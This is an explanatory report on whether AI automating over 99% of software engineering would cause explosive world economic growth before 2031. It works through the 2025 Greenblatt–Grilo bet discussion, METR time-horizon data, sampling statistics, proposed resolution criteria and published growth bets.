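# Would automating software engineering cause explosive world economic growth before 2031, and how can the claim be tested?

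## What the two sides claim, and the terms they use

Software engineering is the work of designing, building and maintaining computer programs. During the 2020s AI systems began to do a growing share of this work, and some forecasters expect them to do nearly all of it by the end of 2030. Some also expect a growth explosion to follow, meaning that the world economy would grow each year far faster than it has in modern times. The two sides disagree about whether automating software engineering would cause a growth explosion, and how quickly.

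That dispute became unusually concrete in 2025, when Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and Vasco Grilo briefly discussed a bet on how far AI would get by 2031. They did so on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can with limited resources, where Grilo is a frequent contributor. They never made the bet, because the stake was too large for Grilo, and Greenblatt was unsure that working out a precise wording would be worth the time.

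### The job and the economy

Writing code is only part of a software engineer's job. Engineers also find out what users need, often from people who cannot say it clearly. They decide how to divide a system into parts, test it, review each other's changes before accepting them, monitor the running program, and repair it when it fails. Much of the job is keeping old code working while everything around it changes.

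Greenblatt encountered the difference between code and the rest of the job in his own tests, described in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering). He chose two projects whose results a program could easily check, each requiring between 3 and 30 person-years of human work, and gave them to AI agents. The agents completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful human work, but their code was low quality, they set odd priorities, and they tended to stop before they had tried hard. He says they lacked "taste", which he often found to be the main bottleneck on engineering tasks with looser specifications.

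A forecast about software engineering has to cover the whole job. If writing code took 40% of an engineer's hours, an AI that wrote every line would still leave the other 60% to people. The automated share is the fraction of the whole job, as it stood in a fixed reference year, that AI does without human labour.

A country's gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services it produces in a year. Real GDP leaves out changes in prices. If bakers raise their prices by 10% and sell the same number of loaves, real GDP doesn't change. Gross world product (GWP) is the total GDP of all countries, and this report always uses it in real terms.

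GWP grows slowly. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put world growth at 3.5% for 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). In December the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, forecast 3.2% for 2026 and 3.3% for each of the next two years, according to The Business Times' *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock* (2026). Growth averaged 3.7% from 2000 to 2019, according to the IMF's April report, cited in NCB Capital Markets' *IMF Cuts the Outlook for Global Growth* (2026). The OECD's forecast already includes productivity gains from AI of 0.2% to 0.6%. Neither institution forecasts explosive growth, but these are central forecasts, which are weak evidence about an outcome that even its proponents consider less than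 50% likely in the period.

Growth rates are easier to compare as doubling times. An economy that grows at a constant annual rate *g* is (1 + *g*)^*t* times its initial size after *t* years, so it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 | 1.3 |
| 15% | about 5 | 4.0 |
| 20% | about 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 30% | about 2.6 | 13.8 |

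One year of 20% growth would add about as much as five and a half years at the OECD's 3.3%. *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, says that output per person grew at about 2% a year over the twentieth century, so ten years at 20% would bring about 90 years of progress at the old pace. People who write about a growth explosion use different thresholds, including 15%, 20% and 30%, so a claim about one means little unless it states its threshold.

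### The exchange of 2025

The conversation began in the comments on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about whether AI systems could be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. One comment argued that the welfare of AI systems would stay far below that of wild animals for decades, because computing power would have to grow about 500-million-fold to match marine arthropods alone. Greenblatt replied that better algorithms could change that estimate, and that "extremely fast economic growth" might bring vastly more computing power, for instance by harnessing much of the sun's energy.

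The next question in the thread was how soon Greenblatt expected such growth, "say >20%/year". He gave a median of maybe 2035, assuming no intentional slowdown. He said he had no ready figure for the 25th percentile, but maybe it was more like 2031.

Grilo then repeated a standing offer to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines, "or what they supposedly imply". Greenblatt thought that sum too small and proposed a different bet, in which Grilo would pay him $50,000 up front and get back a larger sum if AI could not do a typical senior engineer's job by 2031. He picked this milestone because he wanted one that would arrive while people could still intervene. So the only bet with specific terms was about engineering, although the conversation had started with growth. It also concerned what AI would be able to do rather than the share of the work it would actually do.

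Grilo turned it down, though he agreed that AI would largely automate software engineering by 2031. He was "just very sceptical that this will lead to a growth explosion". He guessed that his probability of the work "being automated more than e.g. 99 %" was much lower than Greenblatt's. He added that this might be hard to operationalise, that is, to restate so that named data on a named date show whether it is true. The thread ends with him wondering about unemployment as a measure. The US rate was 4% in 2024, and he gave less than a one-in-three chance that it would exceed 8% in 2027.

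The 99% in Grilo's remark refers to how much of the work AI does, not how sure anyone is that it will be automated. Grilo was comparing two people's probabilities that *S*, the automated share at the end of 2030, will exceed 99%. He said his own was much lower, but gave no number for either.

The correct reading makes his position coherent. To use illustrative figures, someone can hold an 80% probability that AI does more than 90% of the work and a 10% probability that it does more than 99%, and "largely automated" is a fair summary of the first belief. Going from 90% to 99% would remove nine-tenths of the remaining human work, because people would do one hour in every hundred of the original job instead of ten. Grilo also wrote "e.g.", which suggests that he meant 99% as an example of nearly everything, not as a precise threshold.

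### Three claims that can come apart

The exchange conflates three claims, and a forecaster has to assign a probability to each. The automation claim is that the automated share passes 99% before 2031. The growth claim is that a growth explosion occurs before 2031, for example a year in which GWP grows by more than 20%. The causal claim is that passing 99% would cause such an explosion. "Before 2031" means by 31 December 2030. That fits Greenblatt's offer, which counted five and a half years of interest, the time from the middle of 2025 to the end of 2030.

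| | GWP growth exceeds 20% in some year before 2031 | GWP growth stays at or below 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **Automated share passes 99% before 2031** | The automation and growth claims are true. The causal claim gains support, but a third factor may lie behind both events. | The automation claim is true and the growth claim false. This counts against the causal claim, and counts for more the earlier the share passed 99%. |
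| **Automated share stays at or below 99%** | The growth claim is true and the automation claim false. Growth had another source, perhaps a lower automated share. The causal claim goes without a test. | Both claims are false. The causal claim goes without a test. |

Only the top row bears directly on the causal claim, and neither cell in it gives unambiguous evidence. If the share passes 99% in November 2030 and growth for that year is 3%, the result would be weak support for Grilo's position, because nobody expects factories and power stations to be built in six weeks. If the share passes 99% in 2027 and growth is still 3% in 2030, that would be strong evidence against the causal claim, at least in any version that predicts quick results.

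The top left cell has a different difficulty, because an AI that could do the last one percent of engineering, which is full of judgement and unclear requests, would probably also be good at many other jobs. Explosive growth might then come more from automated laboratories or robots than from software. Testing the causal claim requires knowing how the economy would respond if AI did all the software engineering but were no better than before at everything else. No observation will show this directly, so most of the case for or against the claim has to come from argument about mechanisms.

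It is unclear from Grilo's words which of the three claims the two men disagree about. He used the phrase "largely automated" when he expressed scepticism about growth, and did not say what he would expect if the share went past 99%. He may still expect no explosion, in which case he rejects the causal claim. Or he may think that explosive growth depends on the last few percent and that AI will not automate them in time, in which case the disagreement is mostly about the automation claim.

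People also disagree about the causal claim even when they assume much more automation than this. In the Asterisk debate, which concerned a world where AI does the vast majority of all human tasks, one debater gave a 65% chance of explosive growth and the other 10% to 20%. Software engineering is a small part of all human tasks, so anyone who takes the lower view should be at least as doubtful that automating software engineering alone would cause explosive growth.

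### Greenblatt's dates, then and since

Greenblatt and Grilo disagreed less about the growth claim than the talk of a bet suggests. If Greenblatt's 25th percentile was about 2031, he saw roughly a one-in-four chance of growth above 20% a year by then, or somewhat less if "2031" meant some point during that year. His estimate also assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and allowing for that possibility lowers the chance further. So he too thought explosive growth before 2031 was unlikely, and at even odds both men would have wanted to bet against it.

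His numbers also put a ceiling on how strongly he could have believed that an explosion would follow automation within the period. The probability of both events together cannot exceed the probability of the explosion alone, so

P(explosion | automation) ≤ P(explosion) / P(automation).

If Greenblatt's probability of an explosion is 25%, and he thought it as likely as not that the automated share would pass 99% before 2031, his probability of an explosion given that event could be at most 50%. If he gave automation 80%, the maximum would be about 31%. He never stated a probability for the 99% threshold, and he offered the growth dates off the cuff, saying "maybe" twice, so the bound is only as reliable as those dates. Still, it rules out the possibility that Greenblatt is confident both that AI will do nearly all software engineering by 2031 and that the world economy will take off before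 the end of that year.

In February and March 2026, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. The newest models had beaten his expectations twice in a row, and he had seen agents finish software tasks that would take people months or years, as long as the results were easy to check. His post on the Redwood Research blog gives median dates for two milestones, both based on forecaster Ajeya Cotra's notion of "parity". AI reaches parity in a field when firing all the people who work in it would do less damage than going back to the AI of 2020. His median for parity in AI research at the leading company is early 2031. His median is late 2034 for parity in everything that goes into maintaining and improving AI and winning wars, including mining, construction and fully autonomous manufacturing.

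The post gives no new date for 20% growth. The wider milestone is the closest substitute, because an economy can hardly double in under four years on software alone, and its date of late 2034 is close to the 2035 he gave for growth the year before. The update therefore doesn't forecast that the explosion will come before 2031. He calls his numbers unstable on reflection, and, much like his growth dates, they mostly leave out aggressive government action to slow AI down.

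In the post, Greenblatt expects a shorter wait between milestones than the gap between his medians suggests. Each step has some chance of taking a very long time, and the possible delays add up, which pushes the later median out. His medians for parity in AI research and for AI that beats the top human experts at essentially all remote work are about three and a half years apart, but his median for the wait between them, if research parity comes before 2035, is about 1.75 years. He also thinks the wait will tend to be shorter if the first milestone comes early. In a later interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, he put full automation of AI research at around 2030 or 2031 and AI that beats people at every job at around 2033, but said he would expect the second probably within a year of seeing the first.

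Greenblatt's median date of 2035 for growth can't be applied directly to the causal claim, because it accounts for many scenarios where AI progress is slow. Someone who learned in 2028 that AI was doing more than 99% of software engineering could rule those scenarios out and should expect growth sooner. Greenblatt has not said how much sooner.

Grilo has published less about his current view. In September 2026, in a comment under a podcast episode he had shared on the forum, Grilo (2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) wrote that his views about AI risk had "not changed much recently", and put the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at about one in ten million. Someone can expect no catastrophe and still expect very fast growth, so we can't safely infer from this estimate what odds he would now want on explosive growth.

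## Defining and testing "more than 99% automated"

Greenblatt offered a bet on whether AI could "automate a typical senior individual contributor software engineer / research engineer". An individual contributor does technical work without managing anyone, and a research engineer builds the software that AI researchers use to run experiments. Greenblatt added that the engineer should be typical of AI development, or of another moderately important sector, in work that doesn't require vision. AI would also have to be able to do the job as it was in 2025.

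Fixing the job as it was in 2025 matters because engineers give AI whatever it does well and spend their time on what is left. Anyone who tested the job as it stands in 2030 would therefore find engineers busy all day, however much AI had taken over. Greenblatt gave roughly the same reason. With the job fixed in 2025, the test measures how much human time it takes in 2030 to produce what an engineer produced in 2025.

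The vision clause makes the milestone easier to reach by excluding work such as looking at a video game to check whether the shadows fall correctly. If AI stays weak at such work, automating 99% of the job as Greenblatt defines it would mean automating somewhat less than 99% of all software engineering. This is a reasonable tradeoff because the exclusion makes the test cleaner.

His wording includes no percentage because it treats AI as either able or unable to do the job. Grilo was talking about a share of the work, which can't be calculated without deciding how much each part counts.

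### Counting hours

Suppose a team completes 1,000 tasks in a year. Of these, 990 take ten minutes each and ten take a month (160 hours) each. An AI that does all the short tasks and none of the long ones has automated 99% of the tasks but only 9% of the working hours, because the short tasks add up to 165 hours and the long ones to 1,600.

Weighting tasks by current spending can understate automation. If AI does 99 of every 100 hours of work at a hundredth of the human cost, the remaining human hour costs about as much as all the AI's work, so people still account for about half of the spending. A forecaster can avoid this by using weights from the reference year. Hours are a better weight than money because they show how much faster the work could go.

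Let *R* be the hours that a body of work took people in 2025, and *H* the hours that people still put in when AI does as much of it as it can. The automated share is then

*f* = 1 − *H*/*R*.

*H* has to include all the work people do to get the result, such as writing instructions, answering the AI's questions, and reviewing and repairing the code. If a job took 100 hours in 2025, and an engineer now spends one hour on the brief, two on review and one on repairs, *f* is 96%. A measure based only on who wrote the code would count that job as fully automated.

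Hours also give the measure a real unit, because each point of *f* is worth the same amount of human time. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no measure of AI capability has an interval scale, on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement. Equal steps in *f* need not represent equal progress in AI, and going from 98% to 99% may well take far better AI than going from 50% to 51%.

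### Why the last percent matters

If AI did its part of a project instantly, and the human part took as long as before, a project that used to take one year would take 1 − *f* years. The largest possible speed-up is therefore 1/(1 − *f*). If AI instead does its part *s* times as fast as people did, the speed-up is 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*). Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law.

| Automated share *f* | Speed-up if AI's part takes no time | Speed-up if AI works 20 times as fast as people |
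|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 4.2 |
| 90% | 10 | 6.9 |
| 99% | 100 | 16.8 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 19.6 |

Grilo might care about 99% in particular because the limits in the middle column differ by a factor of a hundred between 90% and 99.9%. This difference is easy to overrate, though, because the right-hand column shows that beyond 99% the speed of the AI soon matters more than the share automated.

The same limit applies to the amount of software a fixed workforce can produce. If each project needs only 1% of the human hours it once did, the same people can complete a hundred times as many projects. The AI's speed matters less here because a company can run more copies if it can pay for them.

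All this assumes that nobody can speed up or drop the remaining human work. In practice, a company whose projects wait on a reviewer will try to review less or in batches. The formula gives the limit for the job as people did it in 2025, and some companies will exceed that limit by doing the job differently, and perhaps worse.

A single kind of task that AI does poorly can keep *f* below 99%. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that AI agents finished 79% of its researchers' tasks in monitoring training runs without help, but 25% of those in writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. If an AI could do a quarter of one kind of task that takes up 4% of an engineer's hours, and all of the engineer's other work, the automated share would be 97% and the work could get at most 33 times faster.

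### What AI could do and what it does

Work is automatable if AI could do it as well and as cheaply as people, whether or not people still do it. Greenblatt's milestone refers to automatable work, while Grilo's remark more naturally refers to work that AI actually does. Work can stay unautomated for years after it becomes automatable, for instance if a bank keeps its engineers because it wants a person to be accountable for every change.

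Automation affects economic growth only when AI actually does the work, but whether AI could do the work is much easier to check for a bet. A judge can test one AI system in a few weeks, while measuring the share of work AI actually does requires records from many companies. A forecaster who uses the easier test should say so and expect it to be passed earlier than the harder one.

"As cheaply" also needs a number. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one way to get it, proposed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR compares what an AI and a person must spend to achieve the same improvement, counting wages, computing for experiments and the cost of running the AI. The AI's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the two do equally well, with the AI better value below it and the person better value above it.

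METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. METR then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run, and estimated horizons between zero and $3,300. The best models were cost-effective for an improvement of about 1%, but not for larger ones. METR calls the human cost very uncertain, and cutting the last seconds from a contest entry is harder than most engineering.

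Cost is a constraint at OpenAI too. TechRadar reports that in October 2026 the median researcher there used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and the top 10% of users used at least $23,000 worth. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, $2,400 would buy two eight-hour days of human labour. OpenAI may get far more work than that from its agents, but a test that ignored cost would count work that no ordinary company would pay AI to do.

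If a good engineer would fail 5% of a company's tasks because the requests were confused or impossible, nobody should expect AI to finish 99% of them. A fair test of reliability excludes such tasks, or counts a failure against the AI only where an engineer with the right skills would have succeeded.

### What the present figures measure

The most quoted figure is the share of code that AI writes. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. If writing code takes 40% of an engineer's hours, automating 80% of it saves at most 32% of those hours, making the work at most about 1.5 times as fast.

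Even 32% may be too high. If an engineer still writes the 100 lines a day she wrote before AI, and an AI adds 400 lines of tests and scripts that nobody would otherwise have written, then AI writes 80% of the code but has replaced none of her work.

Greenblatt made a similar complaint in late 2025 in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He thought AI probably already wrote most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed, yet the staff said Claude sped them up by only 20% to 40%. Under the formula for the limit, a speed-up of 1.2 to 1.4 times corresponds to an automated share of 17% to 29%. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, OpenAI has likewise warned that a rise in its own line count need not mean that research is advancing.

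Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to cover more of the job by estimating how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put this at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, who extrapolated the company's data and got Claude leading its research by mid-2027 and perhaps nearly full automation by the end of that year.

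However, Claude leads this work under human supervision, and the supervisors' hours belong in *H*. If Claude led all of Anthropic's research while people spent a tenth of their old hours supervising it, the index would be 100% and *f* would be 90%. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. Work described as "automated" can still take human hours. In the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction.

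The share of tasks that AI finishes unaided looks closer to what a forecaster needs. The best public source for it is the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

These rates could underestimate or overestimate *f*. A task that needed a five-minute correction counts as a failure, although AI did nearly all of it. But the rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to an agent. If those tasks made up 60% of the hours, a 46% success rate would mean that AI did 28% of the work unaided. OpenAI concedes that part of the rise could be because researchers changed what they delegate as the agents improved, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial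 ya completan casi la* (2026).

Success also depends on who decides that a task is finished. SWE-bench is a benchmark that gives AI real problems from public code projects and checks the answers with automatic tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers of such projects reject half of the changes that pass because of poor code quality or broken conventions. The article is a short digest of other people's research, so the exact fraction may be unreliable, but Greenblatt's own tests showed the same weakness.

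### Time horizons

The best-known measure of progress in AI software engineering is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defined it as the time people typically take for tasks that an AI completes with 50% success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the AI's results that relates its probability of success to task length. The time horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%. METR also calculates an 80% time horizon in the same way.

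METR published its latest horizons in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026) cites these figures from The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

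METR had to add longer tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the models. Its earlier time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR also added tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did badly on them. The models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*).

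A one-week time horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a week of an engineer's job. Every task in METR's original suite could be scored automatically, and none involved working with other people. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin emphasizes both limitations, which METR acknowledged, and adds that the human completion times came from a small, unrepresentative group. Most of a senior engineer's difficulties come from other people and unclear goals, so the suite left out much of the work that would make up the last few percent.

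A 50% success rate is also a long way from 99%. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that nobody has data at 95% or 99%, and that real engineers oversee projects lasting months or years. Claude Opus 4.5's fitted horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR's curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length. If it kept that shape up to 99%, the horizon there would be about seven seconds.

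For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested a few months later, the horizons were about 16 hours at 50% and 4 hours at 80%, and the same calculation gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. Both 99% figures are extrapolations. They differ by a factor of about 90 even though the two models were released within half a year of each other, mostly because the data do so little to constrain the far end of the curve.

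Horizons are also shorter outside the benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses figures that Google and OpenAI have released about their own staff's use of AI. He finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

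Part of that gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR's times are for a skilled programmer new to the problem, and a specialist can be up to ten times as fast. At the growth rate METR measured, a gap of 33 to 41 times is only about five doublings, or a year and a half. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict, which is more worrying than the gap for anyone who extrapolates from benchmarks.

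### Jobs, pay and replacing an engineer

Employment figures have the advantage that governments already collect them. Several forecasting questions rely on them, including *When will American software engineers start to face significant disemployment?* on Manifold, a play-money betting site. The question defines significant disemployment as a fall of about 50% in the number of American software engineers or in their median pay, or a mixture such as 25% of each. People who write software under a new job title still count as software engineers.

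The number of employed engineers is an unreliable measure of automation because demand for software can change. The number a country needs is proportional to (1 − *f*) times the amount of software it produces, so its workforce could stay the same size at *f* = 99% if output grew a hundredfold. The workforce could also halve in a recession while AI did very little. The median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the global number of full time programmers working* (2024) is that there will be 91% as many programmers in 2030 as in 2024. If AI did 99% of the work and all those people still did their old job, the world would be producing 91 times as much software. It is more likely that the 28 forecasters expect much less automation, or expect programmers to keep the title and do different work.

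Manifold's *Benchmark Gap #9* addresses the second possibility by asking when companies will stop hiring people for the job "as understood in 2025". It ignores a few exceptions, such as small companies or government departments that refuse to change. But it also treats the job as gone if every engineer has become a manager of AI systems. If the software still needs those managers, their time is human labour, and enough of it would keep *f* below 99%.

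A more direct test would be for a company to pick engineers at random, give their duties to AI for six months, and compare their teams with similar teams that kept all their engineers. This would include the meetings, vague requests and repairs that benchmarks leave out.

The test could also easily overstate automation, because the rest of the team would help the AI. If nine colleagues each spent an extra half hour a week on it, that would total 4.5 hours, or 11% of a 40-hour week, and *f* would be 89%. For *f* to stay above 99%, the whole team together would have to spend less than 24 minutes a week on the AI. Six months may also be too short for bad design decisions to cause visible problems.

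OpenAI researchers have answered a hypothetical version of this question. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 would rather work with the company's newest internal model than have a mid-career engineer's help plus a model from 2024. The group is small and works for the company that makes the model. The researchers were also only stating a preference, and a team that had lost its engineer might still find that it needed one.

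### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose that an AI fails a fraction *p* of all tasks, and a judge draws *n* of them at random. The chance that the AI completes every one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1%, the judge needs enough tasks that an AI failing exactly 1% of the time would get through them all at most once in twenty tries:

0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

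Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 tasks with no failures. If the judge allows one failure, it takes 473 tasks, and if the judge allows two, it takes 628. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995 tasks with no failures.

The test can also fail an AI that meets the standard. An AI with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would complete all 299 tasks without a failure in only 22% of attempts at the test.

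These numbers assume that the tasks are independent. If the 299 tasks came from ten companies, an AI that couldn't work with one company's old code might fail many of that company's tasks. With a correlation of only 0.05 between tasks from the same company, 299 tasks provide about as much information as 122 independent ones. A perfect score would then show only that the failure rate is below about 2.4%.

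Long tasks make testing more expensive. For the failure rate to reflect hours, the judge must draw each task with a probability proportional to its length. In the team with 1,000 tasks, about 91% of the draws would land on tasks that take a month. In a larger population with the same mix, 299 draws would include about 271 such tasks. Having people redo all 271 for comparison would take more than 21 years of working time and cost about $6.5 million at $150 an hour.

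Choosing tasks that a computer can grade would save money but make the sample unrepresentative. Greenblatt estimated in early 2026 that AI's 50% horizon was around 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and need few new ideas, as on METR's suite. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, he thought it was a half to a third as long as on METR's. He argues at Redwood Research that AI does better on easily checked tasks because it can write its own tests and keep improving its answer until it passes, so its mistakes rarely matter.

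A judge who recorded only whether the AI had finished would also miss any human help. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance for his large projects, and later had to remind the AI of its priorities and nudge it to keep going. Two hours is 0.4% of three months' work. He also expected 15 minutes of human tips every day or so to be well worth it. That is 3% of the hours if the AI does a day's work between tips, and 0.6% if it does a week's.

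### Who decides

Greenblatt would have accepted either credible reports from inside AI companies or tests of publicly available systems. In his essay on Anthropic's predictions, he expected company employees to find it fairly easy to tell whether AI had fully automated AI research, but he warned that outsiders might have to wait if a company didn't release its best models.

METR's recent investigation of Anthropic shows the extent and limits of outside scrutiny. METR had access to internal data and about 15 interviews, and wrote a report of about 100 pages on how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. Zvi recounts that Anthropic had the right to remove anything it considered sensitive, and that it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. A bettor who lost on the basis of such a report would have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of that evidence.

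Surveying employees is not an adequate test of whether automation exceeds 99%. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, and that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. Staff had put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Even a true twelvefold speed-up could happen with only 92% of the work automated.

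### A criterion that would settle it

A resolution criterion is the written rule for settling a bet or forecasting question. For the claim that AI will do more than 99% of software engineering before 2031, it could read as follows:

> The claim is true if AI did more than 99% of the work in the second half of 2030. "The work" means what a typical senior software engineer who managed nobody and needed no vision for the job did in 2025. An auditor whom both sides have named in advance draws at least 1,100 tasks at random from the records of at least 50 organisations. Longer tasks are proportionally more likely to be drawn, and each kind of task makes up the same share of hours in the sample as it did in the job in 2025. For each task, the auditor divides the human hours that went into the result by the hours the task would have taken in 2025. Human hours include instructions, supervision, review,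 and repairs in the 90 days after delivery. The ratio is set to 1 if the AI cost more than the engineer would have, or if reviewers who don't know who did the work judge the result worse than an experienced engineer's. The automated share is one minus the average ratio. The auditor may withhold companies' data but must publish the result. If no result is published by 31 December 2031, the bet is void.

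The rule uses the auditor's best estimate of the share and does not require 95% confidence that it exceeds 99%. A scientific claim should meet that standard, but in a bet it would mean that the sceptic wins whenever the result is unclear. With 1,100 independent tasks the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, so an estimate would almost certainly fall on the correct side of 99% if the true share were 98% or 99.9%, but could fall on either side if it were 99.1%.

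Hardly anyone would pay for this audit to settle a private bet, but a cheaper version tests whether the work can be automated. A judge randomly selects 69 tasks from senior engineers' 2025 records, weighted by hours, and gives them to the best publicly available AI, along with the code as it stood at the time. People may answer questions that a colleague would have answered, but may not help otherwise. The claim is true if the AI completes all 69 tasks as well and as cheaply as the engineers did.

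The number 69 makes the bet roughly fair, because an AI that fails 1% of the time has an even chance of passing. But near that threshold, the result depends heavily on luck. An AI that succeeds 97% of the time would pass on 12% of attempts, and one that succeeds 99.7% of the time would fail on 19%. The judge would also have to make sure that the AI hadn't seen the engineers' solutions during training.

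If an expert spent four hours checking each result, the checking alone would cost about $41,000 at METR's hourly rate, four times the most Grilo was willing to bet. For a bet of that size, the two sides would do better to name one person they both trust, give her the definition of *f*, and let her decide from public evidence whether *f* is more likely than not above 99%.

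## Defining a growth explosion and choosing the data that would show it

Growth is easier to check than the share of software engineering that has been automated, because statistical offices already measure growth. But two people who bet on "explosive growth" may find, when the figures come out, that they meant different countries, periods or price indices.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the most carefully worded bet so far, which the economist Benjamin Moll proposed in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if real GDP per person in the United States rises by at least 15% within a year, measured from its earlier peak, by the end of 2033. Otherwise, Moll and Andrew Ho win.

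Moll and Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000, and these 4-to-1 odds imply a 20% probability of fast growth. MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll, while Albanie and Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho. The sums rise with US consumer prices until the bet settles. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give the money to a charity that works on AI safety or other threats to humanity's survival. Nobody has deposited any money, so payment depends on the bettors' reputations.

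### How much growth, and for how long

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined explosive growth as growth in gross world product (GWP) above 30% a year. The question Greenblatt answered in 2025 set the threshold at 20%. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, quote AI industry predictions that also vary, from 10–15% a year, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, to "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which they interpret as 100% a year.

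A high threshold can let the sceptic win the bet despite being wrong about the economy. Moll and Imas already consider growth of 4–5% a year "massive", since 4.7% would make people twice as rich in 15 years. If US output per person grew by 12% every year until 2033, Moll would still win his $10,000, even though the economy would be very different from what he had predicted.

If the threshold is low, something other than AI could push growth past it. US real GDP grew by 18.9% in 1942, when the country was mobilising for war, so a single country has exceeded even 15%. World output has never grown at close to 15% a year, so that threshold is safer for GWP than for US GDP.

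The threshold also needs clear wording. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett bet Ted Sanders that GWP or the world's energy use would exceed "130% of its previous yearly peak value" in some year before 2043. He then made a similar bet with the economist Bryan Caplan on GWP alone. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan asks how GWP could "more than double in a year" when a building permit can take a decade. But 130% of the earlier peak is only 30% growth, so Caplan may have read the clause as growth of 130%. Writing "at least 30% above the earlier peak" would avoid the confusion.

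Some bets cover a longer period than one year. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy, wins his bet with Caplan if GWP in some year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Quadrupling in 20 years requires average growth of 7.2% a year. If GWP grew by 8% every year, Karnofsky would win his bet and Barnett would lose his. If it grew by 31% in one year and 3% in each of the other 19, the results would be reversed, because GWP would end up only 2.3 times as large.

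The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a bet to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected AI to destroy the world with little economic warning. Christiano gave a 25% chance that automation would cause four consecutive years of world economic growth above 10% before 2045, not counting recovery from something like a pandemic. Yudkowsky would win once it was clear that this would not happen, for instance if growth jumped from under 10% to 50%. The bet distinguishes a gradual acceleration from a sudden one, but Christiano found it unsatisfying that Yudkowsky might be paid only just before the end of the world. Before 2031, the four years could only be 2027 to 2030, so a forecaster with that deadline needs a one-year test.

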